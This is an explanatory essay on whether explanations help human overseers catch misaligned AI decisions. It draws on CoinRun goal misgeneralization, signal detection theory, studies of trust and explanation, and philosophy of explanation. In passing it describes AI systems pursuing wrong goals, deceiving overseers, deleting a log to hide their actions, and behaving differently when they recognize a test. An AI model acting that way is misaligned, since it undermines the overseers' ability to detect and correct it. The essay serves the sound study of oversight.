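# Which kinds of explanation help people detect misaligned AI decisions

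## What is a misaligned decision, and what would count as detecting it?

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to make AI decisions understandable to people. It developed around models that sort and score things, such as loan applications, X-ray images or hotel reviews, and now also covers language models and the agents built on them. Depending on the method, an explanation can describe how the system produced the decision, why it chose that decision over an alternative, what change in the circumstances would have led to a different one, or what reasons support it.

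Oversight is one of the main reasons to want explanations. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems, and other governments have written similar rules. The overseer must decide whether to accept, question or stop a system's decision. An explanation helps if the overseer catches more bad decisions with it than without it, and doesn't reject many good ones as a result. Few studies measure this, and fewer still measure it on decisions that were bad because the system was optimizing for the wrong objective.

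### Errors, wrong goals and deception

A decision is misaligned if it serves an aim, or follows a rule, other than the one the system's principals intended. The principals are those the system acts for, such as its developer, the firm that deploys it and the user. Misalignment doesn't depend on the result, so a misaligned decision can turn out fine. If a radiology model looks for tumours, as intended, but misses a faint one, that is an ordinary error rather than a misaligned decision.

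Goal misgeneralization is a different kind of failure, in which a trained system competently pursues a wrong goal that matched the intended one during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. In the best known one, the researchers trained an agent to play a simple video game called CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system so that it collects more of a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which gives the only reward. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent with the coin in random reachable places, it still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Getting the coin and going right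 had led to the same reward throughout training, and going right appears to have been easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues call the reward they trained the agent on the intended objective, $R$, and the reward that its behaviour appears to maximize the behavioral objective, $R'$. On their definition, goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of $R$ in new conditions while its behaviour still looks goal-directed. To make "goal-directed" precise they take a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions the agent runs through, and compare two probabilities for it. One is the average probability of $\tau$ over agents that each pursue some reward function. The other is the average over "devices", policies that optimize nothing in particular. If the agents make the trajectory likelier than the devices do, and the reward is low, then the system has a goal and it is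 the wrong one. Bayes' rule gives a distribution over which goal it might be:

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

where $\eta(R)$ is how plausible the goal was beforehand. The answer is a distribution because behaviour rarely settles the matter. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall instead of simply heading right, and the researchers had to run further experiments before they could favour "go right".

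Agents also make ordinary errors in the same game. An agent that dies on an obstacle or gets stuck has failed for lack of skill, and Langosco and colleagues count such cases separately. A score alone can obscure the difference. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained with the coin always on the right still picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A dummy policy that cycles at random among three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50% of levels, because the coin is often in the way. An overseer who saw only the trained agent's score might mistake the agent for a somewhat clumsy coin collector. In one level, the trained agent stood jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

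In these toy cases, the remedy is more varied training. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Both fixes require someone to notice the ambiguity beforehand, which an explanation would ideally help them do. The problem also extends beyond games. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups goal misgeneralization with a failure of language models called emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow material, such as harmful advice, leaves a model broadly misaligned.

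A model deceives its overseer when it causes the overseer to hold a false belief as a way of achieving some aim. Psychologists tend to define deception by the deceiver's state of mind. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) takes from that literature a definition in which the deceiver means to foster a belief that "the deceiver considers false". Whether a language model considers anything false is contested, so a definition that requires only the false belief and its role in achieving the model's aim is easier to work with. Langosco and colleagues warn that a system that competently pursues the wrong goal may deceive its operators because doing so serves that goal. People are also bad at detecting lies, even when the liar is human.

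An overseer needs different evidence to detect errors, wrong goals and deception. Checking the answer is enough to detect an error. It doesn't reveal a wrong goal when that goal and the right one lead to the same answer, as they did on every CoinRun training level, so the overseer has to find out which rule the system follows. Deception adds the problem that the suspected system may have written the explanation. Most experiments with people measure whether they catch wrong answers, usually ordinary mistakes by a classifier, so the results apply to wrong goals and deception only by analogy.

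### Where explanations get their content

Much of the research uses feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score meant to show how much it influenced the output. For text, the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the words. Another source of explanation is a language model's reasoning text (also known as chain of thought), which the model writes step by step before its answer. White-box tools read a model's internal values instead of only its inputs and outputs. One of them is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can try to name.

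An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the decision. "The agent ran right because the coin was there" is an unfaithful explanation of the CoinRun agent, though it would look convincing on the training levels. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) points out that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve people's understanding. A faithful printout of a million internal values, for example, would help nobody. But an explanation that leaves out the rule the agent actually followed seems unlikely to help people catch a wrong goal, except by luck or by contradicting itself.

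### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Suppose an overseer reviews a batch of decisions and flags the ones that look misaligned. The hit rate $H$ is the share of misaligned decisions that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of aligned decisions that the overseer flags. Both rates are needed to judge the overseer, since one who flags everything has a perfect hit rate.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, puts the two together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to people who oversee AI. The model behind it is simple. Every decision gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Bad decisions give more of it on average, but the two distributions overlap, and the overseer flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is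 the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The usual formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets them out, are

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns a proportion into a distance: $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.8)$ is about 0.84 and $z(0.2)$ about −0.84. A $d'$ of zero means that the overseer can't tell bad decisions from good ones at all. A positive $c$ means reluctance to flag, and a negative $c$ means readiness to.

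Suppose an overseer reviews 100 decisions, 10 of them misaligned. Without an explanation, the overseer flags 5 of the 10 misaligned decisions and 18 of the other 90. With an explanation, the overseer flags 8 of the 10 and 45 of the 90.

| | Bad decisions flagged | Good decisions flagged | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| With the explanation | 8 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 0.84 | −0.42 |
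| For comparison: an explanation that helps | 8 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 1.68 | 0 |

$d'$ is 0.84 both without the explanation ($z(0.5) - z(0.2) = 0 + 0.84$) and with it ($z(0.8) - z(0.5) = 0.84 - 0$). The overseer is no better at telling misaligned decisions from good ones, only more suspicious of all of them. Telling the overseer to flag more decisions would have had the same effect. Hits alone would give the impression that the explanation had improved detection, because they rose from 50% to 80%. But the share of flags that were justified fell from 5 of 23 to 8 of 53.

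Making people more suspicious doesn't require an explanation, but it can still be worthwhile. The 3 extra catches come with 27 extra false alarms, so the change is worthwhile if missing a misaligned decision is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, which might well be true for an agent that can move money or shut down servers.

The formulas for $d'$ assume normal distributions with the same spread. If that assumption fails, a shift of threshold alone can change $d'$. Estimates of $d'$ are also imprecise when there are few bad decisions. With ten, a single flag changes the hit rate by ten percentage points.

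The pattern in the example also appears in real data. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some got no help. Others got a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, either on its own or with an explanation and cues about uncertainty. Compared with no help, the recommendation alone lowered the criterion by 0.19, and the recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34, meaning that people became readier to say the theme was present. Neither version had a significant effect on $d'$, and overall accuracy didn't differ between groups, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed the shift in the criterion. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the criterion. Participants were looking for themes,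 not AI mistakes. Each also did only ten training trials and ten test trials, so the estimates of $d'$ are noisy, and the absence of an effect on sensitivity is weaker evidence than the shift in the criterion.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives the best broad picture of how well people catch AI mistakes in general. It pools over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis, deepfakes and predictions of rearrest. When a person's first judgment and the AI's advice disagreed, people stuck to their own view 80% of the time if the advice was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. If rejecting advice counts as flagging it, those are the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and they give a $d'$ of about 0.43. So people can tell bad advice from good to some extent, but not well. Explanations didn't obviously change this. Among expert dermatologists,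 advice with an explanation did no better than advice without one.

### Why trust and satisfaction can't stand in for detection

Counting hits and false alarms takes a lot of work, because the experimenter has to know which decisions are bad and show people enough of them. Many studies have instead asked people whether they trust the system, like the explanation and feel that they understand, which is much easier.

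*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether proxy tasks and subjective measures such as trust predict how well people make decisions with an AI's help. Participants judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, right three times out of four, recommended an answer. For half the session it showed four similar plates whose fat content was known (an inductive explanation), and for the other half it listed the main ingredients it had recognized (a deductive one). People trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists, 3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale, and 63% preferred it. But when the AI was wrong, they got the right answer 63% of the time with the similar plates and only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists.

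A rough check using group averages suggests that the similar plates made people somewhat better than the lists did at telling good advice from bad, as well as somewhat more willing to reject it. The question had two possible answers, so a correct answer against a wrong recommendation is a hit, and a wrong answer against a correct recommendation is a false alarm. The false-alarm rates were 22% with the plates and 19% with the lists. Combined with the hit rates, these give a $d'$ of about 1.10 for the plates and 0.83 for the lists.

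Self-rated understanding was no better a guide to error detection. People rated their understanding higher with an explanation than without one (3.84 against 3.67), but their ratings didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, even though their performance when the AI was wrong differed by 15 points. In a separate version of the task, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict what the AI would decide, a common test of whether people have understood an explanation. People scored 64% with either kind. In a think-aloud study with 11 participants, many said that errors were easier to spot with the similar plates, but accepted wrong recommendations more often when shown those plates.

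It makes sense that these measures give different results, because trust is a feeling about the system in general, while detection requires treating its good and bad decisions differently. An explanation that made every decision look reasonable would get very high trust and satisfaction ratings but make detection worse. Buçinca and colleagues mention a similar result from an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias. A high trust rating therefore isn't even weak evidence that an explanation helps people detect misaligned decisions.

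### What an explanation could be worth, and what people get from it

An explanation may fail to improve detection because it contained nothing useful, or because people didn't manage to use the ample useful information it contained. The remedy is a new method in the first case and training or a better display in the second, but researchers can't distinguish the two cases by measuring $d'$ or accuracy.

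Guo and colleagues offer a way to do so. They start from a decision problem, which consists of the actions open to the user, the possible states of the world with their probabilities, and a utility $u(a,s)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. For an overseer the states might be "misaligned" and "fine", and the actions "flag" and "accept". Then they imagine an ideal user who knows all the relevant probabilities, sees some signal $V$ and always picks the best action:

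$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_a\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,u(a,s) \mid V = v\,]\Big]$$

Without any signal, the ideal user can only pick the action that is best on average, which yields $R_\varnothing$. The gap $R_V - R_\varnothing$ is the most that the signal could be worth to anyone. The behavioral value of the explanation is real people's average utility with it minus their average utility without it, measured in a randomized experiment. Guo and colleagues place the human-complementary value between these two. It is what an ideal user could still add to the information already in people's unaided decisions.

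The choice of utility matters a great deal. In the batch of 100 decisions above, an ideal user who has no signal and cares only about accuracy accepts everything and is right 90 times. The overseer was right 77 times without the explanation and 53 times with it. This mostly shows that plain accuracy is a bad utility when bad decisions are rare and serious.

One of their results is that an ideal user who already has the input and output gains nothing from an explanation computed entirely from them. Such explanations can help real users only because people don't extract all the information the input and output contain.

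This result has a limit that matters for misalignment. On a CoinRun training level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that just goes right behave identically, so even an ideal user couldn't distinguish them by their observations and actions there. An explanation that draws on the agent's internal values isn't determined by the input and output, so it could give even an ideal user new information. Moving the coin could too. This is a reason in principle to expect more from white-box tools when the agent has the wrong goal, but whether people can use them is an empirical question.

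Guo and colleagues illustrated their method with Lai and Tan's experiment on deceptive text. Half of the hotel reviews in the experiment were genuine, and paid human writers had made up the other half. A simple classifier identified 87% of the reviews correctly, while unaided participants managed 51.1%, no better than guessing. Participants' accuracy was 61.9% when they saw the classifier's verdict and 72.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the ten most heavily weighted words.

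Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that highlighted words at random, and it produced most of the gain that the real feature-attribution heatmap did. In the reanalysis, the real heatmap added 10 points of accuracy over the verdict alone (95% interval 7 to 13), two similar reviews shown as examples added 8 (4 to 11), and the random heatmap added 7 (3 to 10). Random highlighting gives no information about whether a review is genuine. The likely explanation is that any heatmap made people follow the classifier more often, which improves accuracy when the classifier is right 87% of the time, whatever their reason for following it.

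Lai and Tan's own figures support this reading. People shown the real heatmap followed the classifier in 78.7% of cases. Together with their accuracy and the classifier's, this implies that they rejected about 26% of its wrong verdicts and about 21% of its right ones, a $d'$ of just under 0.2. The difference in trust between right and wrong verdicts wasn't statistically significant with that heatmap. So the explanation that raised accuracy the most left people nearly unable to do an overseer's job, which is to tell when the classifier is mistaken. If the classifier had been misaligned, the extra willingness to follow it would have done harm.

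Guo and colleagues estimate that an ideal user could have used the reviews to do roughly 50 points better than guessing, so the real heatmap provided about a fifth of the possible gain. A second study they reanalysed, on whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, had less room for improvement. None of the explanations in that study changed accuracy by more than about two points, and nearly all of them added almost nothing to what people's unaided judgments already contained.

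They also ran a small test that comes closer to misalignment. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. Qwen3-14B, another language model, stood in for human users and had to say which kind of model had produced a given text. Some of these simulated users also saw the most important features from a sparse autoencoder, with descriptions in plain language. Three features contained almost all the information an ideal user would need, but seeing them raised accuracy by only 2 points, and seeing five raised it by 4. The test shows that a white-box explanation can contain the answer even when its reader mostly misses it.

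### What an overseer needs besides information

Even a perfect explanation can't make oversight work by itself. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require, so the policies mainly provide a false sense of security. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that simply adding a human to the process doesn't ensure better outcomes.

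*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must be able to change what the system does or what results from it, know enough about the situation and the available remedies, be in control of their own actions, and want to reduce the risk. An overseer whose stop button isn't connected to anything fails the first condition, and one whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander fails the third. Explanations provide only part of the knowledge the second condition requires, because the overseer also has to know what the system was supposed to do.

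*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the knowledge part into three conditions. The relevant cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. A heatmap that puts heavy weight on an irrelevant word makes a cue available. Whether the overseer notices it, and takes it for a sign of a wrong rule rather than a quirk of the display, depends on training, layout and time. Gaube and colleagues add that people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive monitoring, and that employers often set productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Participants in a short paid experiment face neither problem, so laboratory detection rates may well overstate how much explanations help in practice, although online participants also tend to have less expertise and less at stake than professionals.

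## How do causal-mechanistic, contrastive, counterfactual and justificatory explanations differ?

A decision can have several correct explanations, because people who ask why it happened may want to know different things. An overseer may want the steps that led to the decision, the difference between it and some alternative, the change that would have prevented it, or a good reason for it. Philosophers developed accounts of all four long before anyone needed to explain a neural network. Their distinctions matter for oversight because a correct answer to one of these questions can be false or useless as an answer to another.

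### Causal-mechanistic explanation

In the mid-twentieth century, most philosophers of science followed Carl Hempel, who held that to explain an event is to derive it from general laws and the circumstances. Wesley Salmon objected that a regularity can support a prediction without explaining anything. People can predict a storm from a sudden drop in a barometer's reading, but it is the drop in air pressure that explains the storm.

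Salmon's alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* describes in detail, was to trace the causal processes that lead to an event and the points where they interact. A causal process is continuous in space and time and can carry a mark. Salmon's favourite example was a rotating spotlight in the middle of a round room. A red filter on the lamp colours the beam all the way to the wall, so the beam is a causal process. Red cellophane on the wall colours the moving spot only where the spot crosses it, so the spot isn't one. (Salmon later replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as momentum and electric charge.)

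Christopher Hitchcock found a gap in Salmon's account. When a player's chalked cue hits a billiard ball, the ball carries away a blue chalk mark as well as momentum. Salmon's account doesn't show why the momentum belongs in an explanation of the ball's movement and the chalk doesn't. Hitchcock argued that an explanation has to show which earlier properties the outcome depended on. Salmon largely conceded the point, accepting that an explanation needs both the causal connections and the facts about which properties are relevant.

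Neural networks are an extreme case of Hitchcock's problem, because researchers can always record every calculation between an input and an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this record the "straightforward explanation". It amounts to a proof that the network gives that output for that input, but it is usually neither concise nor illuminating. It includes the calculations that made no difference to the decision along with those that did.

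*Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. In the heart, the entities are chambers, valves and muscle, and the activities include contracting and opening. Someone who explains blood flow in these terms can leave out the atoms.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) provides a test of whether a given part matters. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y:

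$$P(Y \mid do(X=x)) \neq P(Y \mid do(X=x')) \quad \text{for some } x, x'$$

Here $do(X=x)$, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting X to the value x from outside, in a way that can affect Y only through X. Where two routes from X to Y might cancel out, Woodward also holds other variables fixed. Pushing the barometer's needle down doesn't bring on a storm, so the needle doesn't cause storms. Slowing the ball changes where it goes, but wiping the chalk off it doesn't. The CoinRun researchers intervened in this sense when they moved the coin.

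Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on this tradition to define mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms neural networks have learned. On their definition its explanations are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable:

- A model-level explanation concerns the network itself, and not the larger system of prompts, tools and sampling around it. Reading a language model's reasoning text therefore doesn't qualify.
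- An ontic explanation refers only to real entities. If someone claims that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk, the explanation goes step by step but isn't ontic, because there is no aether.
- A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a continuous chain from cause to effect. "All metals expand when heated" doesn't do this for a hot rod. An account of how its atoms vibrate harder and move further apart does.
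- A falsifiable explanation yields predictions that a test could prove wrong.

They also distinguish two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it implies at each layer closely match the network's own. The hypothesis that the CoinRun agent locates the coin and moves towards it is behaviourally faithful, or close to it, on the training levels. But if the agent doesn't use the coin to choose its direction, the hypothesis isn't explanatorily faithful even there. So a causal-mechanistic explanation could expose a wrong goal before it leads to any bad behaviour.

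That assumes researchers can find the right explanation and infer a goal from it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and produced explanations that both looked valid but contradicted each other. The paper's definition also excludes telic explanations, which explain something by its purpose, such as "the heart exists to pump blood". "It's trying to reach the right-hand end" is a telic explanation. An overseer with a perfect account of the agent's mechanism would still have to work out what the agent was trying to do.

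### Contrastive explanation

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, started from questions instead of causes. An explanation, on this theory, is an answer to a why-question, and a why-question has three parts:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

$P_k$ is the topic, the fact to be explained. $X$ is the contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives. $R$ is the relevance relation, which fixes what kind of reason the questioner wants. The same words can therefore express different questions. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why he ate the apple rather than the pear, and then "Eve offered him an apple" is a good answer. It may also mean why he ate the apple rather than refusing it, in which case the questioner probably wants Adam's motives.

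A why-question also presupposes that its topic is true and the alternatives are false. If either presupposition fails, the proper reply is what van Fraassen calls a correction. Suppose an overseer watches the CoinRun agent on a training level and asks why it took the upper path to get the coin rather than the lower one. The question mistakenly presupposes that the agent was trying to get the coin. Answering that there was an enemy on the lower path would compare the two paths correctly but wouldn't correct that mistake.

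Salmon and Philip Kitcher objected that van Fraassen's theory doesn't adequately limit the relevance relation, so almost anything could count as an explanation of anything. Peter Lipton's difference condition is stricter. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose Smith has paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones doesn't. Few people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, so Smith's syphilis gives little reason to expect it. But if only Smith had syphilis, it explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. It doesn't explain why Smith has paresis rather than someone else who also had untreated syphilis.

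The choice of foil therefore matters a lot, yet questioners rarely state it. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he answered that the money was there. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he committed robbery at all. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people work out the foil a questioner has in mind. They wrote 15 short vignettes, five scenarios in three versions each, and divided 200 people into four groups. In one scenario, Sally opens a window. The first group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three options the questioner meant. The other three groups judged, respectively, what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, and what could have happened instead.

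Judgments of what could have happened instead best predicted the foil, correlating at 0.82 with the first group's choices, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for expectations formed beforehand. This is probably because an event changes which alternatives seem possible. In one version, Frank wants cooler air, but opening the window wouldn't help much. Once people learn that Sally opened it anyway, they naturally ask why she didn't turn on the air conditioning.

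Language models did this less well. Llama-3.1-70B's usual choice matched the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2's in 10, Mistral-7B's in 6 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. With three options, random guessing would match about 5. The models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first, so newer models, or the same ones allowed to reason, may do better. The vignettes also concerned everyday actions, not AI decisions. Even so, Besch and Gerstenberg sensibly suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil.

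Their result also suggests a problem that stating the foil doesn't solve. If people's foils come from what they would have expected instead, they will tend to ask a useful question only after something has surprised them, and the CoinRun agent did nothing surprising during training. Committing to a foil may also narrow people's search. In *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation*, a study with 340 adults, people who committed to one contrast were worse at discovering other patterns that predicted the outcome. Someone who asks why Alex rather than somebody else ate the cake will look for differences between people and may miss differences between foods.

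### Counterfactual explanation

In *Causation* (1973), David Lewis defined an event e as dependent on an event c if e wouldn't have occurred had c not occurred. If a chain of such dependences leads from c to e, c is a cause of e. To decide what would have happened without c, one considers the possible worlds where c doesn't occur that are otherwise most similar to the actual world. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), Lewis argued that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. A true counterfactual does that, but the information can be very thin, since "without c, no e" leaves open how c led to e.

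Backup causes are a well-known problem for counterfactual tests. Suppose two children throw stones at a window, and the first stone breaks it just before the second would have. The first stone caused the break, yet the window would have broken without it. Similarly, if an AI model relies on a forbidden cue but would have reached the same decision from a permitted one, removing the forbidden cue doesn't change the decision, so a simple counterfactual test will not detect that the model relied on it.

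Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell adapted the idea of the closest possible world to machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). Their method searches for the closest change to the input that flips the decision:

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here $x$ is the actual input, $x'$ the altered one, $f$ the model and $y'$ the outcome the person wanted. The first term is small when the altered input leads to that outcome. The second term, $d$, is the distance between the two inputs. Wachter and her colleagues suggest scaling each feature by how much it typically varies in the data. The search raises the weight $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to $y'$.

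Because the method looks for the smallest change, it can miss the most important cause. Suppose a lender's model gives one point for every £10,000 of income, subtracts two points for certain postcodes and approves anyone with at least 3 points. An applicant who earns £45,000 and has one of those postcodes scores 2.5. Another £5,000 of income or a different postcode would have led to approval. If £10,000 of income and a change of postcode each count as one unit of distance, the search picks the income, at a distance of 0.5. The explanation "You would have got the loan with an income of £50,000" is true, but it leaves out the postcode, which lowered the score by as much as £20,000 of income would raise it.

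Income and postcode are both causes of the refusal by Woodward's test, because intervening on either would change the decision. Wachter and her colleagues recommended offering several different counterfactuals, which would help here if one of them involved the postcode.

### Justificatory explanation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists three kinds of reason that philosophers of action distinguish. A normative reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is one that the agent takes to count in favour of the action and acts on. An explanatory reason helps to explain the action, whether or not it justified the action or motivated the agent.

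Othello kills his wife, Desdemona, because he wrongly thinks she has been unfaithful. His case shows that normative, motivating and explanatory reasons can differ. He has no normative reason to kill her. His motivating reason is her supposed infidelity. His belief that she was unfaithful and his jealousy are both explanatory reasons, but he doesn't take either to count in favor of killing her.

The example of a government taxing sugary drinks is closer to the overseer's problem. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it, but the government may introduce it because some ministers hold shares in a firm that sells low-sugar drinks. The public justification would then be just as good as if the ministers cared only about children's health. This decision would fit the definition of misaligned, even though the tax might be the right policy.

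Donald Davidson made the general point in 1963. He held that a reason combines a desire or other "pro attitude" with a belief that the action will serve it. He observed that someone may have a reason to do something, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it" (Speaks, 2004, *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*). Davidson thought the reason must also cause the action. Even that may not be enough. A climber might want to be rid of the weight of another man on the rope, and know that loosening his hold would do it. If this thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens, his desire and belief have caused the movement, but he didn't let go for that reason.

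People don't always know their own reasons. In experiments mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who chose among identical items tended to take the one on the right. When asked why, they said it had some superior feature. Their justification was sincere but left out the bias that had influenced them.

It's debatable whether AI systems have motivating reasons. The CoinRun agent, for example, probably doesn't take anything to count in favour of anything. For detecting misalignment, it is enough to treat a motivating reason as the consideration that actually made the difference in the system's processing. This definition still separates errors from wrong goals. In an example of Bernard Williams's, Sam orders a gin and tonic and gets a glass of petrol that looks just like one. If he drinks it, he is acting on false information, but his aim is fine. An AI agent that deletes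 a log because it misread the file name has also made a mistake, while one that deletes the log to hide what it did is misaligned. In both cases, there might be a normative reason for deleting the log, such as that the disk was nearly full.

### One decision, explained in four ways

If the coin in a CoinRun test level is within reach to the agent's left but the agent runs right, a causal-mechanistic explanation would trace how the network turns the image of the level into that action. In an invented example, some internal features might respond to ground, gaps and enemies and raise the score for moving right, while the feature that responds to the coin has almost no effect on that score.

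A contrastive explanation of why the agent ran right instead of turning back would be that the open ground ahead raised the score for going right, and nothing, including the coin, raised the score for going left. One counterfactual explanation would be that the agent would have stopped if a high wall had blocked its way. Another true but more useful one would be that the agent would have run right wherever the coin had been.

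A justification is hard to find, because the intended objective gives the agent no reason to run away from a coin within reach. Running right brings the agent closer to the end of the level, but this counts in favour of the decision only for someone who accepts the wrong goal.

An overseer would hardly need an explanation here, since the behaviour is odd enough by itself. It's harder on a training level, where an agent that seeks the coin and one that just goes right make the same moves. Faithful explanations of those moves would look like this:

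| Explanation | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that just goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic | The coin's position raises the score for moving right | The score for moving right is high wherever the coin is |
| Contrastive: why right rather than left? | The coin is on the right and not on the left | Training favoured moving right and not moving left |
| Contrastive: why jump rather than walk? | There is an enemy ahead | There is an enemy ahead |
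| Counterfactual: coin behind the agent | It would have turned back | It would have kept going right |
| Counterfactual: no enemy ahead | It would have walked on | It would have walked on |
| Justificatory | The coin is on the right, and the task is to get it | The coin is on the right, and the task is to get it |

The justification is the same for both agents, and so are the two explanations that mention the enemy. All of them are true, but they can't help anyone to tell the agents apart. Bayes' rule makes this precise. When an overseer receives an explanation E, the odds that the agent has the wrong goal become

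$$\frac{P(\text{wrong} \mid E)}{P(\text{right} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{wrong})}{P(E \mid \text{right})} \times \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

If the explanation would be the same for both agents, the first ratio on the right-hand side is 1 and the odds do not change. The other explanations in the table change the odds because they depend on whether the coin had any effect.

### Where the kinds overlap

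These kinds of explanation overlap. If someone asks why a delivery robot took the long road rather than the short one, the answer might be that its camera failed to detect the short road, which is a causal explanation, or that the short road passes a school at closing time, which is a justification. Both answers are contrastive because they explain why the robot took one road rather than the other. A counterfactual such as "The window wouldn't have broken if the baseball hadn't hit it" states a cause but leaves out the mechanism. Causal explanations also depend on contrasts and counterfactuals. Woodward's test is a counterfactual about an intervention, and according to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), the only role of context in his theory is to fix the contrast class. If Davidson was right that reasons are causes, a faithful report of a motivating reason is also a causal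 explanation.

These kinds of explanation are easy to confuse because English speakers use "because" for all of them. On a training level, "The agent ran right because the coin was there" is true of both agents if it means that the coin was a good reason to run right, but true only of the agent that seeks the coin if it means that the coin caused it to run right. An overseer who reads a justification as a causal explanation will conclude, without evidence, that the agent has the right goal.

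### What each kind could reveal

Causal-mechanistic explanations should reveal misalignment in the widest range of cases. They can differ between an aligned system and a misaligned one even when the two behave identically, and they needn't rely on what the system writes about itself, which matters most if the system is deceptive. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that there are too many possible inputs for a purely behavioural explanation to cover case by case. Such an explanation has to omit some inputs or group them together, which makes it unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. The difficulty with causal-mechanistic explanations is inferring a system's goal from its internal parts. If that is the main obstacle, people in experiments should gain more from a clear description of the few features that matter than from a more complete account of the network.

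Contrastive explanations should help people detect misalignment when the decision and the foil rank differently under the intended goal than under the AI's actual goal, and hardly at all otherwise. Detection should therefore be better when an experimenter who knows the hidden goal picks the foil than when participants pick it themselves.

The usefulness of a counterfactual explanation depends a lot on who chooses the change. A change that separates the intended cue from the wrong one, such as moving the coin, can show which cue the system is using, but a search for the smallest change may well return something else. When the system itself supplies the explanation, the overseer can often check a counterfactual by making the change and running the system again, though a system that recognizes the test could behave differently during it.

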